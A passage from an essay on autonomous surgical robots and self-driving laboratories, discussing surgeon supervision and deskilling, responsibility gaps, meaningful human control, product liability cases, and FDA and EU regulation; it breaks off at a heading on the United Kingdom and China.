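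Planned handovers could cover some of those cases. Before the first clip, while the patient is stable, the robot could stop and ask the surgeon to identify the cystic duct. The surgeon would make a decision, with as much time as necessary, instead of waiting for something to go wrong. To limit automation bias, the surgeon should mark the duct before seeing the robot's answer. Budzyń and colleagues mention "cognitive forcing techniques" of this general kind as a possible remedy for deskilling.

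The number of machines each person supervises also matters. A specialist watching five robots over video links would treat more patients than a specialist watching one, and might be less bored, but would know less about the state of each operation and could not rescue two patients at once. A hospital could schedule the operations so that their dangerous moments don't coincide.

Supervisors need practice to keep their skills from fading. Bainbridge recommended a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, training on a simulator. She warned that no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Checklists may help with known faults. *Robotic Malfunction Checklist* (Desir, Gopal and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in simulated operations with 31 surgeons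 and surgical trainees, some of whom had a checklist for the most frequent malfunctions of a da Vinci robot. The same kind of trial could measure how well surgeons rescue an operation when an autonomous robot goes wrong.

If a robot became clearly safer than surgeons, every operation that a surgeon did by hand to stay in practice would expose that patient to extra risk for the benefit of others. Practice in simulation avoids this risk. Supervisors of the most reliable robots would also have the fewest real emergencies to learn from. As Bainbridge observed, the most successful automated systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training people.

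## Who is morally responsible when no human made the decision?

A supervisor who fails to stop a bad cut at least had a chance to stop it. A fully autonomous robot needs nobody to watch it, so the decision to make a particular cut may not be any person's decision at all. This section asks whether anyone then deserves blame. (Who has to pay is a legal question, which the next section covers.)

Philosophers usually hold that people can be blamed only if they had control over what happened and knew what they were doing. Blame would be unfair without both, according to *Owning Decisions*, an article about AI that helps people decide. A surgeon lacks control if someone knocks their arm, and lacks knowledge if they are working from a mislabelled scan. But ignorance excuses only people who could not reasonably have known better, so it does not excuse a surgeon who never looked at the scan.

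These conditions are fairly easy to apply to ordinary machines. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes the usual rule, under which the operator is responsible if the machine works as its maker specified, and the maker is responsible if it does not. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is at fault, unless the candle exploded, in which case the maker is. Instructions matter because they tell operators what the machine will do, which gives them control over it.

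### A wrong cut

Suppose a company trains a robot on recordings of gallbladder operations. In trials, it cuts the main bile duct instead of the cystic duct in 2 of 1,000 operations, close to the rate of serious duct injuries in ordinary keyhole surgery. The company reports this figure, and a hospital committee reviews it and approves the robot. A surgeon judges a patient suitable, starts the robot and leaves the room. The patient's ducts lie in an unusual position, and the robot clips and cuts the wrong one. Nothing has broken, and everyone has followed the instructions.

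### The argument for a gap

Matthias's argument has five steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough.
2. The maker of a learning machine does not write the rules it acts on. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers, which nobody can read as rules. The company can test the robot, but it cannot look up how the robot tells two ducts apart.
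3. The operator often cannot make up for this. A person cannot supervise a machine that is too fast or has better information, and some machines exist because no expert is available.
4. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be justly held responsible. This is the responsibility gap.
5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work, so the gap will not go away.

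Matthias was thinking especially of machines that keep learning in use, such as lifts that adapt to the traffic in a building. These machines learn by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. If the robot in the example stopped learning before the hospital bought it, the argument is weaker, because the company could test the exact version that operated.

The weakest part of the argument is its standard of prediction, because people are often responsible for risks they know only statistically. In a footnote, Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge. He thinks that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't help to settle who is responsible, because it doesn't guarantee that there will be no errors. But a surgeon who recommends a dangerous operation has to answer for the recommendation, even though they can't know which patients it will harm. Similarly, the company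 knew that its robot would injure about one patient in 500, but not which patients.

Sparrow (2007) makes a related argument about weapons in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and asks who could be tried for the crime.

- **The programmers.** If they warned that the machine might attack the wrong targets, whoever deployed it took on that risk. A machine that learns and chooses can also act in ways they neither predicted nor controlled. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
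- **The commanding officer.** An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that a shell may land in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks this reasoning covers existing weapons, but not a machine that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders would no longer determine what it does.
- **The machine.** Holding it responsible would require being able to punish it, and it cannot be punished unless it can suffer.

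Sparrow then adds the moral premise that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He allows for accidents, but he thinks it is wrong to use a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible.

The argument is less convincing in a hospital. Sparrow's machine acts on something like its own desires and values. He compares it to a child soldier, who is too independent for a commander to control but too immature to blame. A robot that mistakes one tube for another has no aims that compete with the surgeon's, so it is more like the artillery. Medicine also accepts that a careful surgeon can injure a patient without deserving blame. Sparrow's premise would still count against surgical robots if most of the injuries they caused were nobody's fault.

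### Did someone accept the risk?

One reply is that there is no responsibility gap, because people knowingly chose to use a machine that would sometimes fail. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, accept this in some cases. For example, a properly trained commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable system can be to blame for the civilians it kills.

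In the gallbladder case, the company, the committee and the surgeon are all responsible for the decision to use the robot, but they deserve blame only if the risk was unreasonable. If the robot was about as safe as a surgeon and the company reported its results honestly, the injury looks like an ordinary surgical complication. If the company had instead left patients with unusual anatomy out of its training data and hidden this from the hospital, its managers would clearly be to blame, because they would have had control and knowledge.

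The philosophers Simpson and Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being at fault. They would accept blameless failures by robots if the risk is as low as technology allows, both overall and for each person affected. The condition about each person matters because a committee that looked only at the average would miss a higher risk to some patients. If one patient in ten has unusual ducts and all the injuries happen to those patients, their risk is one in 50 rather than one in 500.

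Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care with AI, and that engineers should not be the ones to decide. This is a fair criticism, but regulators, doctors and patients could write the missing standard.

Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies the gap for a different reason. He sees responsibility as a flexible set of practices, including demanding answers and getting people to do better. *Find the Gap* quotes his remark that often "we want to see that the future is better than the past." The injured patient could demand an explanation from the company and insist that it retrain the robot. That would be valuable, but it would not answer Matthias's question of whether anyone deserved blame. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* notes that writers seem to mean different things by "responsibility", so some of them may not really disagree.

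Kiener (2024) argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, with many people responsible for the same harm. This fits the example well if it means that the company, the committee and the surgeon all owe the patient an explanation, though in practice each could also blame the other two.

*Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* attributes to List the idea that an AI system could itself be responsible, as an organisation can. But unlike an organisation, the robot cannot apologise, pay compensation or change its rules, so blaming it would give the patient nothing and might let the company avoid responsibility.

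### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think both sides treat several problems as one. They distinguish four kinds of responsibility, each of which AI can weaken.

| Kind of responsibility | What it involves | Possible gap in the gallbladder case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for a wrong | Everyone has a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | Explaining one's actions to other people | The surgeon cannot tell the patient why the robot chose that duct |
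| Public accountability | Public bodies explaining their decisions to citizens | A public hospital cannot explain its approval because the company keeps the details secret |
| Active responsibility | Recognising a duty to prevent harm and being able to carry it out | Everyone assumes that someone else has checked the robot on unusual anatomy |

The division is useful because a remedy for one gap may do nothing for another. Software that explained the robot's choice would help the surgeon talk to the patient, but an explanation after the operation doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the mistake. A compensation fund would pay the patient but leave the mistake unexplained. Only the gap in active responsibility arises before the injury, so it is the one most worth closing. If asking about unusual ducts had clearly been one person's job, the patient might not have been hurt.

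Some of these gaps in responsibility are older than AI. Large organisations have long caused harms to which many people each contributed a little. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands.

### Designing for meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* explains that having a person present is not enough, because the machine may work too fast for that person to intervene effectively. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two conditions that designers could aim for in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

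Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it could respond to good reasons for acting differently, and if that process was their own. Someone with a severe phobia may fail the first condition, and someone who has been brainwashed may fail the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the process to include machines.

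Their **tracking** condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts. For the robot, the facts include which tube is which:

- if a tube were not the cystic duct, the robot would not treat it as the cystic duct;
- if a tube were the cystic duct, the robot would treat it as such.

Both must hold across a wide range of circumstances, because a system can get the right answer for the wrong reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe image software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. Suppose the surgical robot had learned to cut whichever tube was on the left, because that was correct in nearly all its training recordings. It would work in most patients, but it would not be tracking the cystic duct. It would also fail to track the surgeon's reasons if it continued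 when the anatomy was unclear, where a surgeon would want it to stop.

The **tracing** condition requires at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can and cannot do, and who accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. The idea is familiar from drunk driving, where the driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. Similarly, a pilot should check the aircraft's systems before relying on them, and its designers have to make that check possible. In the gallbladder case, the surgeon should have asked which patients the robot had been tested on, and the company should have been able to answer.

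A robot could meet both conditions without a supervisor, so meaningful human control does not rule out full autonomy. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a self-driving car in its own lane, with readable signs and fairly predictable traffic, but a living abdomen is much less predictable.

The proposal is more useful for preventing responsibility gaps than for assigning blame afterwards. If nobody understood the robot's limits, the tracing condition implies that the hospital should not have used it, but does not establish who was at fault. Tracking is also a matter of degree. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone must set a reasonable threshold for reliability, and a robot above that threshold will still make some mistakes that are nobody's fault.

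### Agreeing to answer in advance

A person of sufficiently high standing could also close the gap by voluntarily accepting "blank check" responsibility for whatever an autonomous machine does, as Champagne and Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*. For example, the hospital's medical director might sign an agreement to do this before the robot's first operation.

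The patient would then know who had to answer for a mistake, and the director would have a strong reason to study the trial results before signing. Sparrow's objection to punishing people for what they could not control is weaker when they agreed beforehand to take the blame. But agreeing to take the blame is different from deserving it. A careful director can sincerely promise to explain, apologise and put things right without being guilty of the robot's wrong cut.

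The agreement also has to be voluntary, and the person who signs needs the power to refuse the robot or withdraw it from use. If the hospital made a junior surgeon sign as a condition of employment, it would be choosing a scapegoat in advance.

### The search for someone to blame

The philosopher John Danaher described a "retribution gap" in 2016. People who suffer serious harm often want someone to be punished. If a robot caused the harm, that desire may remain even though nobody is a fitting target. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite his concern that this could encourage scapegoating.

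When something goes wrong with an automated system, people may well blame whoever was closest to the machine. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title term for cases in which people wrongly blame someone who had little control over the system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation. An *Observer* column about Elish's work applies the term to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and to Air France pilots.

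In 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its sensing system failed. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who could have intervened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Uber and Arizona also shared responsibility, because Uber had chosen to test unfinished features on public roads and Arizona had allowed this in order to attract technology companies.

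In the gallbladder case, the surgeon is the obvious person to blame because the patient has met the surgeon but probably nobody from the company. Even if the surgeon had stayed to watch, it would be unfair to blame them for failing to stop scissors that closed in less than a second. Blaming the surgeon would be fairer if the robot had paused before the first clip, shown which duct it had chosen and waited, and the surgeon had approved the choice without looking. Most real cases will lie between these two. A surgeon who looked carefully but trusted the machine too much has made a mistake that the hospital could have predicted, since automation bias is well known. The hospital should share the blame, especially if it gave the surgeon little time or discouraged people from overruling the robot.

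Danaher later argued, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some choices are wrong or painful whichever way a person decides, and handing them to a machine could spare people that burden. This might apply to deciding which of two dying patients gets the only available robot, but not to the bile duct case, because there the robot made a wrong choice when a right one existed.

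### What the patient agrees to

A patient's consent makes surgery permissible and shows that the patient accepted certain risks, but it does not excuse carelessness. If the company hid a weakness in the robot, the patient never agreed to the risk from that weakness.

A patient who agrees to "robotic surgery" may imagine a surgeon at the controls, or at least in the room, as patients did in the study mentioned in the last section. So the hospital should tell the patient plainly which decisions the robot makes, whether anyone will be watching, and who will finish the operation if the robot stops. It should also give the robot's results for similar patients, say how uncertain those results are, and offer an operation by a surgeon if one is available.

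The patient may not need to know how the robot recognises a duct. Surgeons can't fully explain how they recognise one either, and patients still consent to their operations. But a patient can ask a surgeon what they plan to do if the anatomy is confusing. Someone at the hospital needs to know the robot well enough to answer that question about the robot, which is close to what the tracing condition requires.

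Consent is weakest where autonomous robots might be most useful. A stroke patient may be unable to speak, and if no specialist is within reach, the only alternative to the robot may be no treatment. Treating the patient may still be right, but the hospital then has to justify the risk without claiming that the patient freely accepted it.

### When the harm comes from a published finding

Suppose a self-driving laboratory reports that a new coating stops surgical clips from slipping. A journal publishes the result and a manufacturer adopts the coating. Three years later, clips begin to fail inside patients. The laboratory's instrument had failed to distinguish two similar chemicals, and its software had accepted the faulty reading.

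Matthias noted that the creator of an autonomous system may not learn of a fault until much later. By then, the laboratory may have replaced its software and the staff may have left. But the delay gives people chances to catch the error. Nobody could have checked the robot's cut in the second before it happened. The laboratory's staff, the journal's reviewers and the clip manufacturer, however, could all have asked for the test to be repeated on a different instrument. A false finding is therefore less likely than a bad cut to be nobody's fault. The greater danger is the problem of many hands, in which the finding goes unchecked because each person assumes someone else has checked it.

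Authorship is one way to decide who vouches for a result. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many journals follow, requires authors to agree to be accountable for the work. It says AI tools should not be listed as authors because they cannot be responsible for the work's accuracy. Even a machine that chose every experiment cannot answer critics on its own account or suffer damage to its reputation.

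Scientists who publish a machine's research have to vouch for choices they did not make. They can do this honestly if they limit what they claim and check what matters most. For example, they could confirm that the instruments were calibrated, that samples with known answers gave the right results, and that a different method reproduced the main finding. They should also state which decisions the software made. Someone who signs hundreds of machine-generated papers a year without such checks is not vouching for them. Taking credit should also mean taking responsibility, so a scientist who accepts a prize for a machine's discovery cannot reasonably blame the machine when another of its findings is wrong.

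Naming responsible authors does not ensure that they check the work well enough. A-Lab's claims about new materials had human authors, but outside chemists found the errors.

Someone also has to withdraw a finding that turns out to be false. Authors can ask for a retraction, and a journal's editors can retract a paper without their agreement. Since authors move or retire, the institution that runs the laboratory should take over investigating complaints and warning anyone using the result, which in this case includes the clip manufacturer. In a self-driving laboratory, someone must also remove the false result from the laboratory's own data, or the software will keep using it to choose new experiments.

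## Who is liable, and who decides whether such machines may be used?

Before a surgical robot is first used on patients, a regulator decides whether the company may sell it. If the robot then cuts a patient's bile duct, the patient needs repair surgery whether or not anyone deserves blame, and a court decides whether someone has to pay for the injury. The rules for both decisions developed around machines that a person controls.

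This section discusses the claim arising from the gallbladder case in the last section. A hospital committee had approved the robot. After the surgeon left the room, it cut the wrong duct in a patient with unusual anatomy.

### Suing the surgeon or the hospital

Most claims for medical injuries allege negligence, which requires the patient to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable professional would have, and thereby caused the injury. If a surgeon was at the controls, another surgeon can study the records and testify about what went wrong. The FDA's view of surgical robots fits this approach. Lee and colleagues explain that if every cleared robot is under the surgeon's direct control, the surgeon is entirely responsible for the safety of the procedure.

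In the gallbladder case, the surgeon made no cut, so there is no surgical error to prove. The patient could argue that the surgeon should have chosen ordinary surgery, but only if a scan had shown the unusual ducts or the company had warned about them. If the surgeon had stayed to supervise, the patient could allege that the surgeon failed to step in, but that claim would probably fail on causation because the scissors close too fast for anyone to stop them.

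A hospital can be liable as an employer for the negligence of its staff. The law does not count a robot as an employee, so if no member of staff was negligent, the hospital owes nothing on this ground.

The hospital also has its own duties, such as maintaining its equipment and checking that its surgeons are competent to use it, which is called credentialing. These duties matter more when no surgeon is at the controls, because the hospital is in effect credentialing the robot. The patient's lawyer could ask whether the committee requested separate results for patients with unusual anatomy. But the committee was negligent only if a reasonable hospital would have requested them, and no hospital has yet bought such a robot, so there is no normal practice to compare the committee's decision with.

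### Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical

*Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (2017), decided by the Washington Supreme Court, is the leading American case on what a robot's maker must tell a hospital. In 2008 a surgeon used a da Vinci robot to remove Fred Taylor's prostate. The surgeon had done 80 to 100 such operations by open surgery, but only two with the robot, both under an experienced colleague's supervision. Taylor's was his first robotic prostate removal without supervision.

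Intuitive, the robot's maker, had advised surgeons to choose patients with a body mass index below 30 and no earlier surgery on the lower abdomen, and to tilt the patient steeply head-down. Taylor had a body mass index of 39 and had had three lower abdominal operations, and because of his weight the surgeon did not tilt him. Taylor's rectum tore during the operation. He suffered lasting disabilities and died about four years later. A doctor testified that the complications had hastened his death.

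The surgeon and the hospital settled before the trial, which left Intuitive as the only defendant. The jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning the surgeon. But the trial judge had not told the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital, so the Supreme Court set the verdict aside and ordered a new trial, without deciding whether Intuitive was liable.

Intuitive had relied on the "learned intermediary" doctrine, under which the maker of a medical product meets its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, who knows the patient and can judge what to pass on. The court held that a doctor is not an intermediary between the maker and the hospital. The hospital bought the robot and decides who may use it, so it needs the warnings to set its own requirements. The court compared it to an airline, which needs the aircraft's manual as much as its pilots do. The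 hospital had credentialed the surgeon after two supervised operations, while experts testified that surgeons gain confidence with the robot only after 150 to 250.

The court also held that the new jury should apply strict liability to the warnings, asking whether they were adequate rather than whether Intuitive had been careful in writing them.

Lawyers who defend manufacturers criticised the ruling. Miller (2017), in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers’ Duty to Warn*, called it a "significant and unwarranted expansion" of the duty. The law firm Morrison Foerster called it an outlier that other states were unlikely to follow. The ruling binds courts only in Washington State, but its reasoning suits autonomous robots. The learned intermediary doctrine assumes that a doctor exercises independent judgement about the product. As the robot takes over more of that judgement,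 it makes less sense to treat a warning to the doctor as a warning to the patient.

Intuitive could also blame the surgeon. The court allowed the jury to consider whether the surgeon's negligence had ended the company's liability, since he had gone against three pieces of its advice. The maker of the gallbladder robot would have nobody to blame in this way. But a duty to warn does not help the patient much if the company had not noticed the weakness, and the patient would then have to show that the robot was defective.

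### A defect that nobody can point to

American law generally recognises three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect makes one item differ from its design, a design defect affects every item, and a warning defect means the product's warnings are inadequate.

The gallbladder robot has no manufacturing defect, because its software is identical to every other copy. To prove a design defect in many states, the patient has to describe a feasible design that would have been safer. That is straightforward for a saw without a guard, but a learned policy has no faulty line of code to point to. An expert might have to retrain the policy on different recordings and show that the new version would have avoided this cut without making worse mistakes elsewhere, which few patients could afford.

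It would be much cheaper to argue that the robot should have paused before the first clip and asked a surgeon to confirm the duct. A jury could easily understand that alternative. If such claims succeeded, companies would have a strong reason to keep a human involved in the operation.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union has tried to solve this problem of proof with *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, which replaces rules from 1985. As before, an injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that anyone was careless. The new rules treat software as a product, including software used over the internet, and the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

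The patient's claim against the robot's maker might go like this:

1. The patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the surgeon's report that the robot had cut the wrong duct.
2. The court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which might include the robot's logs, its test results and a breakdown of its training data. The company may have to organise this material so that others can understand it.
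3. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective.
4. If the company complies but the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided that the patient shows that they are likely.
5. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

Germany's version goes further on disclosure. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), German courts can also order suppliers and regulators to disclose evidence. An independent expert can examine secret material such as source code or training data, and at first only the other side's lawyers see the results.

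The new rules also cover changes after the sale. Under the old rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect arose later. That defence is no longer available if the defect came from a software update under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of a necessary safety update. Courts will consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it is defective, as Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it back on the market counts as its manufacturer. A hospital group that retrained the robot on its own patients and supplied it to other hospitals might therefore take on the manufacturer's liability.

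The two sides could still dispute whether the robot was defective, which means less safe than a person is entitled to expect. The company would argue that its robot injures patients about as often as surgeons do, and that nobody is entitled to expect perfection. The patient would answer that people with unusual ducts faced a risk of perhaps one in 50, and that nobody told them. The patient has the better argument if the company could have found this weakness by testing. If the risk was spread evenly across patients and honestly reported, a court could well decide that there was no defect, and the patient would get nothing even though product liability is "strict".

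Manufacturers also have a "development risk" defence, which frees them from liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This should rarely help the maker of the gallbladder robot, since surgeons have long known about unusual ducts and anyone could have tested for them. Countries may limit the defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for most products.

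### Which countries are ready?

EU countries have to write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service from that day. A robot that a hospital installed earlier stays under the 1985 rules, even if it injures someone years later.

In late summer 2026, Reed Smith counted three countries with finished laws (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven at an earlier stage and five with no known public progress, including Spain and Greece. Germany published its law on 27 October. Sweden will be late, because its law has a proposed start date of 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Ireland's government said it would meet the deadline, but Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December that the government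 had still not published a draft.

The delays matter because a patient generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Courts in countries that are late in putting the directive into national law must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible, but they may not be able to create a new right to evidence by doing so.

### The rules the EU withdrew

National law, not the Product Liability Directive, still governs a patient's negligence claim against a surgeon or hospital. In 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order AI providers to hand over evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025 after concluding that governments were unlikely to agree on it, according to Digital Policy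 Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*.

Italy has since adopted similar rules. Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, under which people harmed by AI get access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and the right to claim directly from the defendant's insurer. The decree also makes it a crime to omit mandatory safeguards or human oversight for a high-risk AI system if the omission endangers life or safety.

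In October 2026, the European Parliament debated whether to revive the withdrawn directive. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members want AI companies to be liable as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU's AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the Act mainly sets out what companies must do before and after they sell a system. It does not give an injured patient a right to compensation, so it cannot replace a liability law.

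Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, wants new rules to also cover harm during testing and development. For surgical robots, the gap in protection is small, because EU medical device law already requires countries to have insurance or a similar arrangement for people injured in clinical trials. The gap is larger for laboratories, where an experiment may hurt someone who never agreed to take part.

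### Paying without proof of a defect

Some proposals would compensate the patient even if the robot was not defective.

One option is strict liability for the operator, which here means the hospital. In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. The patient would have to prove only that the robot caused the injury. The hospital could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, and would be much better placed to do so than the patient.

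The main objection is that this treats robots more harshly than surgeons. If a careful surgeon cuts the wrong duct, neither the surgeon nor the hospital has to pay, but the hospital would have to pay every time an equally safe robot made the same mistake. Suppose the robot injures 0.23% of patients and the average payment is $500,000 (an invented figure). The extra cost would be $1,150 per operation, which might lead a hospital to avoid a robot that was slightly safer than its surgeons. But the hospital chose to replace the surgeon and benefits from the savings, so it seems fair for it to pay for the injuries too.

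Compulsory insurance would ensure that whoever is liable can pay, which matters if a small company goes bankrupt after a faulty update. But the premium would be hard to set. A trial of 300 patients without an injury shows only that the injury rate is probably below 1%. With the same average payment, the expected cost could be anything up to $5,000 per operation. Insurers also rely on losses being mostly independent, whereas one bad update could injure patients in every hospital that uses the robot. They might refuse to cover the robot, in which case compulsory insurance would effectively ban it.

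A no-fault fund would compensate injured patients without a lawsuit. New Zealand already has a public scheme that covers injuries from medical treatment, and in return people generally cannot sue for compensation. A fund for surgical robots could charge manufacturers a fee for each operation. It would pay patients sooner than a lawsuit would, but manufacturers could become less careful if they all paid the same fee. To reduce this risk, the fund could charge more for robots with worse safety records and reclaim money from companies that had hidden a defect. Someone would still have to decide whether the robot or the patient's disease had caused the harm.

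No EU country appears close to creating such a fund for autonomous robots. The German parliament has asked its government to look into compulsory insurance for the EU representatives of foreign manufacturers, and into a privately financed fund for product liability claims, but the request is not binding.

A no-fault fund is the best of these options for the gallbladder patient, who may have no claim against anyone else. Limiting the fund to injuries caused by robots would be hard to justify to a patient who suffered the same injury from a careful surgeon, so it would work better as part of a scheme for all surgical injuries.

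### How a surgical robot reaches the American market

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. The class largely determines the route to market and how much evidence the company needs.

| Risk | Usual route | What the company has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Class I (low) | Usually no review before sale | Compliance with general rules |
| Class II (moderate) | 510(k) | The device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate |
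| Class I or II, with no predicate | De Novo | General rules or special controls are enough to make the new type of device reasonably safe and effective |
| Class III (high) | Premarket approval | The device's own evidence shows that it is safe and effective |

The FDA put the first surgical robot in Class II in 1993 and has classified later ones the same way. Of the 49 robots that Lee and colleagues found, the FDA authorized 44 through the 510(k) route and five through De Novo. The three most autonomous, at level 3, were all authorized through 510(k).

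How much a machine may do alone can depend on the approval process as much as on engineering. Yip and Das give the example of the MAKO robot for bone surgery, which stops the surgeon from cutting outside a planned area. In their view, there was little technical reason for the surgeon to hold the tool. The surgeon held it because of what the FDA considered safe to hand over to a computer.

A weakness of the 510(k) route is "predicate creep". Each new device has to resemble its predicate, but a long series of small changes can produce something very different from the first device. For example, a surgeon might fully control the first version of a clip applier. The next version lines up the clip automatically, the one after that closes it when the surgeon presses a button, and a later one closes it without the surgeon's command. Each change may look minor, but by the end the surgeon no longer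 chooses when the clip closes. A device that gets through the De Novo route could start such a series, because it can serve as a predicate for others.

The FDA can stop the series by finding that a change raises new questions of safety. It should always find this when a robot takes over a decision that a surgeon used to make, however similar the hardware is.

Lee and colleagues report speculation that robots at levels 4 and 5 would go into Class III. Premarket approval would require much better evidence, but it costs more and takes longer. Small companies and companies making robots for less common operations might be unable to afford it.

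Premarket approval could also make it harder for patients to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that this approval blocks most state-law claims that a device was unsafe or had inadequate warnings, unless the company broke federal requirements. Devices cleared through 510(k) generally lack this protection. A fully autonomous robot that passed the strictest review before sale might therefore face the least scrutiny in court. If the trials had missed the risk to people with unusual ducts, those patients could lose the kind of claim that Taylor's family brought.

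### Approving changes in advance

A company normally needs a new FDA review if it changes a device in a way that could significantly affect safety, which is awkward for software that the company wants to retrain often. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. In the plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. It can then make those changes without another application.

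For the gallbladder robot, a plan might allow retraining on more recordings of unusual anatomy if the new version passes a fixed set of tests. The plan could not extend the robot's use to appendix removal, because the intended use has to stay the same.

The protection depends on how demanding the tests are. If a plan required 200 successful test operations, passing them would show only that the failure rate was probably below about 1.5%, and that limit is more than six times the serious injury rate of ordinary keyhole surgery. This might be enough evidence for a small correction, but not for a policy that has been retrained to recognise ducts.

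### Would a level 5 robot be practising medicine?

In the United States, the FDA decides which devices companies may sell, while the states decide who may practise medicine. Lee and colleagues report a concern that robots at levels 4 and 5 would count as practising medicine because they make independent decisions. They therefore suggest that medical societies should help to evaluate these robots.

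An implanted defibrillator acts on its own but doesn't need a medical licence, because a doctor chose the treatment. The same reasoning could apply to a robot that clips a duct after a surgeon has decided to remove the gallbladder.

It works less well for a level 5 robot, which would change the plan when it found something unexpected and might abandon the operation. States require a licence to make those decisions. Unlike device approval, licensing also lets a medical board question a doctor about one patient and suspend them for poor judgement. A robot cannot hold a licence under current law, so a state would have to make a licensed doctor responsible for its decisions or create a new kind of permit. The first option is simpler, but the licence no longer protects the patient if the doctor only signs the forms.

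### Europe after the 2026 delay

In the EU, independent organisations called notified bodies check higher-risk medical devices before sale. The AI Act adds duties for AI systems that need such a check, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties for medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

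The Omnibus also lets the Commission lift particular AI Act requirements where device law already gives equal protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has only gained time.

Articles 14 and 26 of the Act matter most for full autonomy. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign that oversight to competent people. A hospital that let the gallbladder robot operate on a patient unsupervised would have trouble complying. The Omnibus allows the Commission to limit Article 14 for medical devices, but not Article 26. From August 2028, EU law will therefore come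 close to requiring supervised autonomy. Companies may argue that monitoring several robots remotely is enough, and the Act does not clearly rule that out.

A company that sells the first unit of a robot model before August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid major changes, including ones that would make the robot safer.

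A separate proposal from December 2025 would revise device law itself. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) says the proposal would put some software in a lower risk class and let companies rely more on laboratory and computer-based tests. Relying more on such tests would be a mistake for an autonomous robot, because simulators are still far too inaccurate to measure rare injuries.

### The United Kingdom and China

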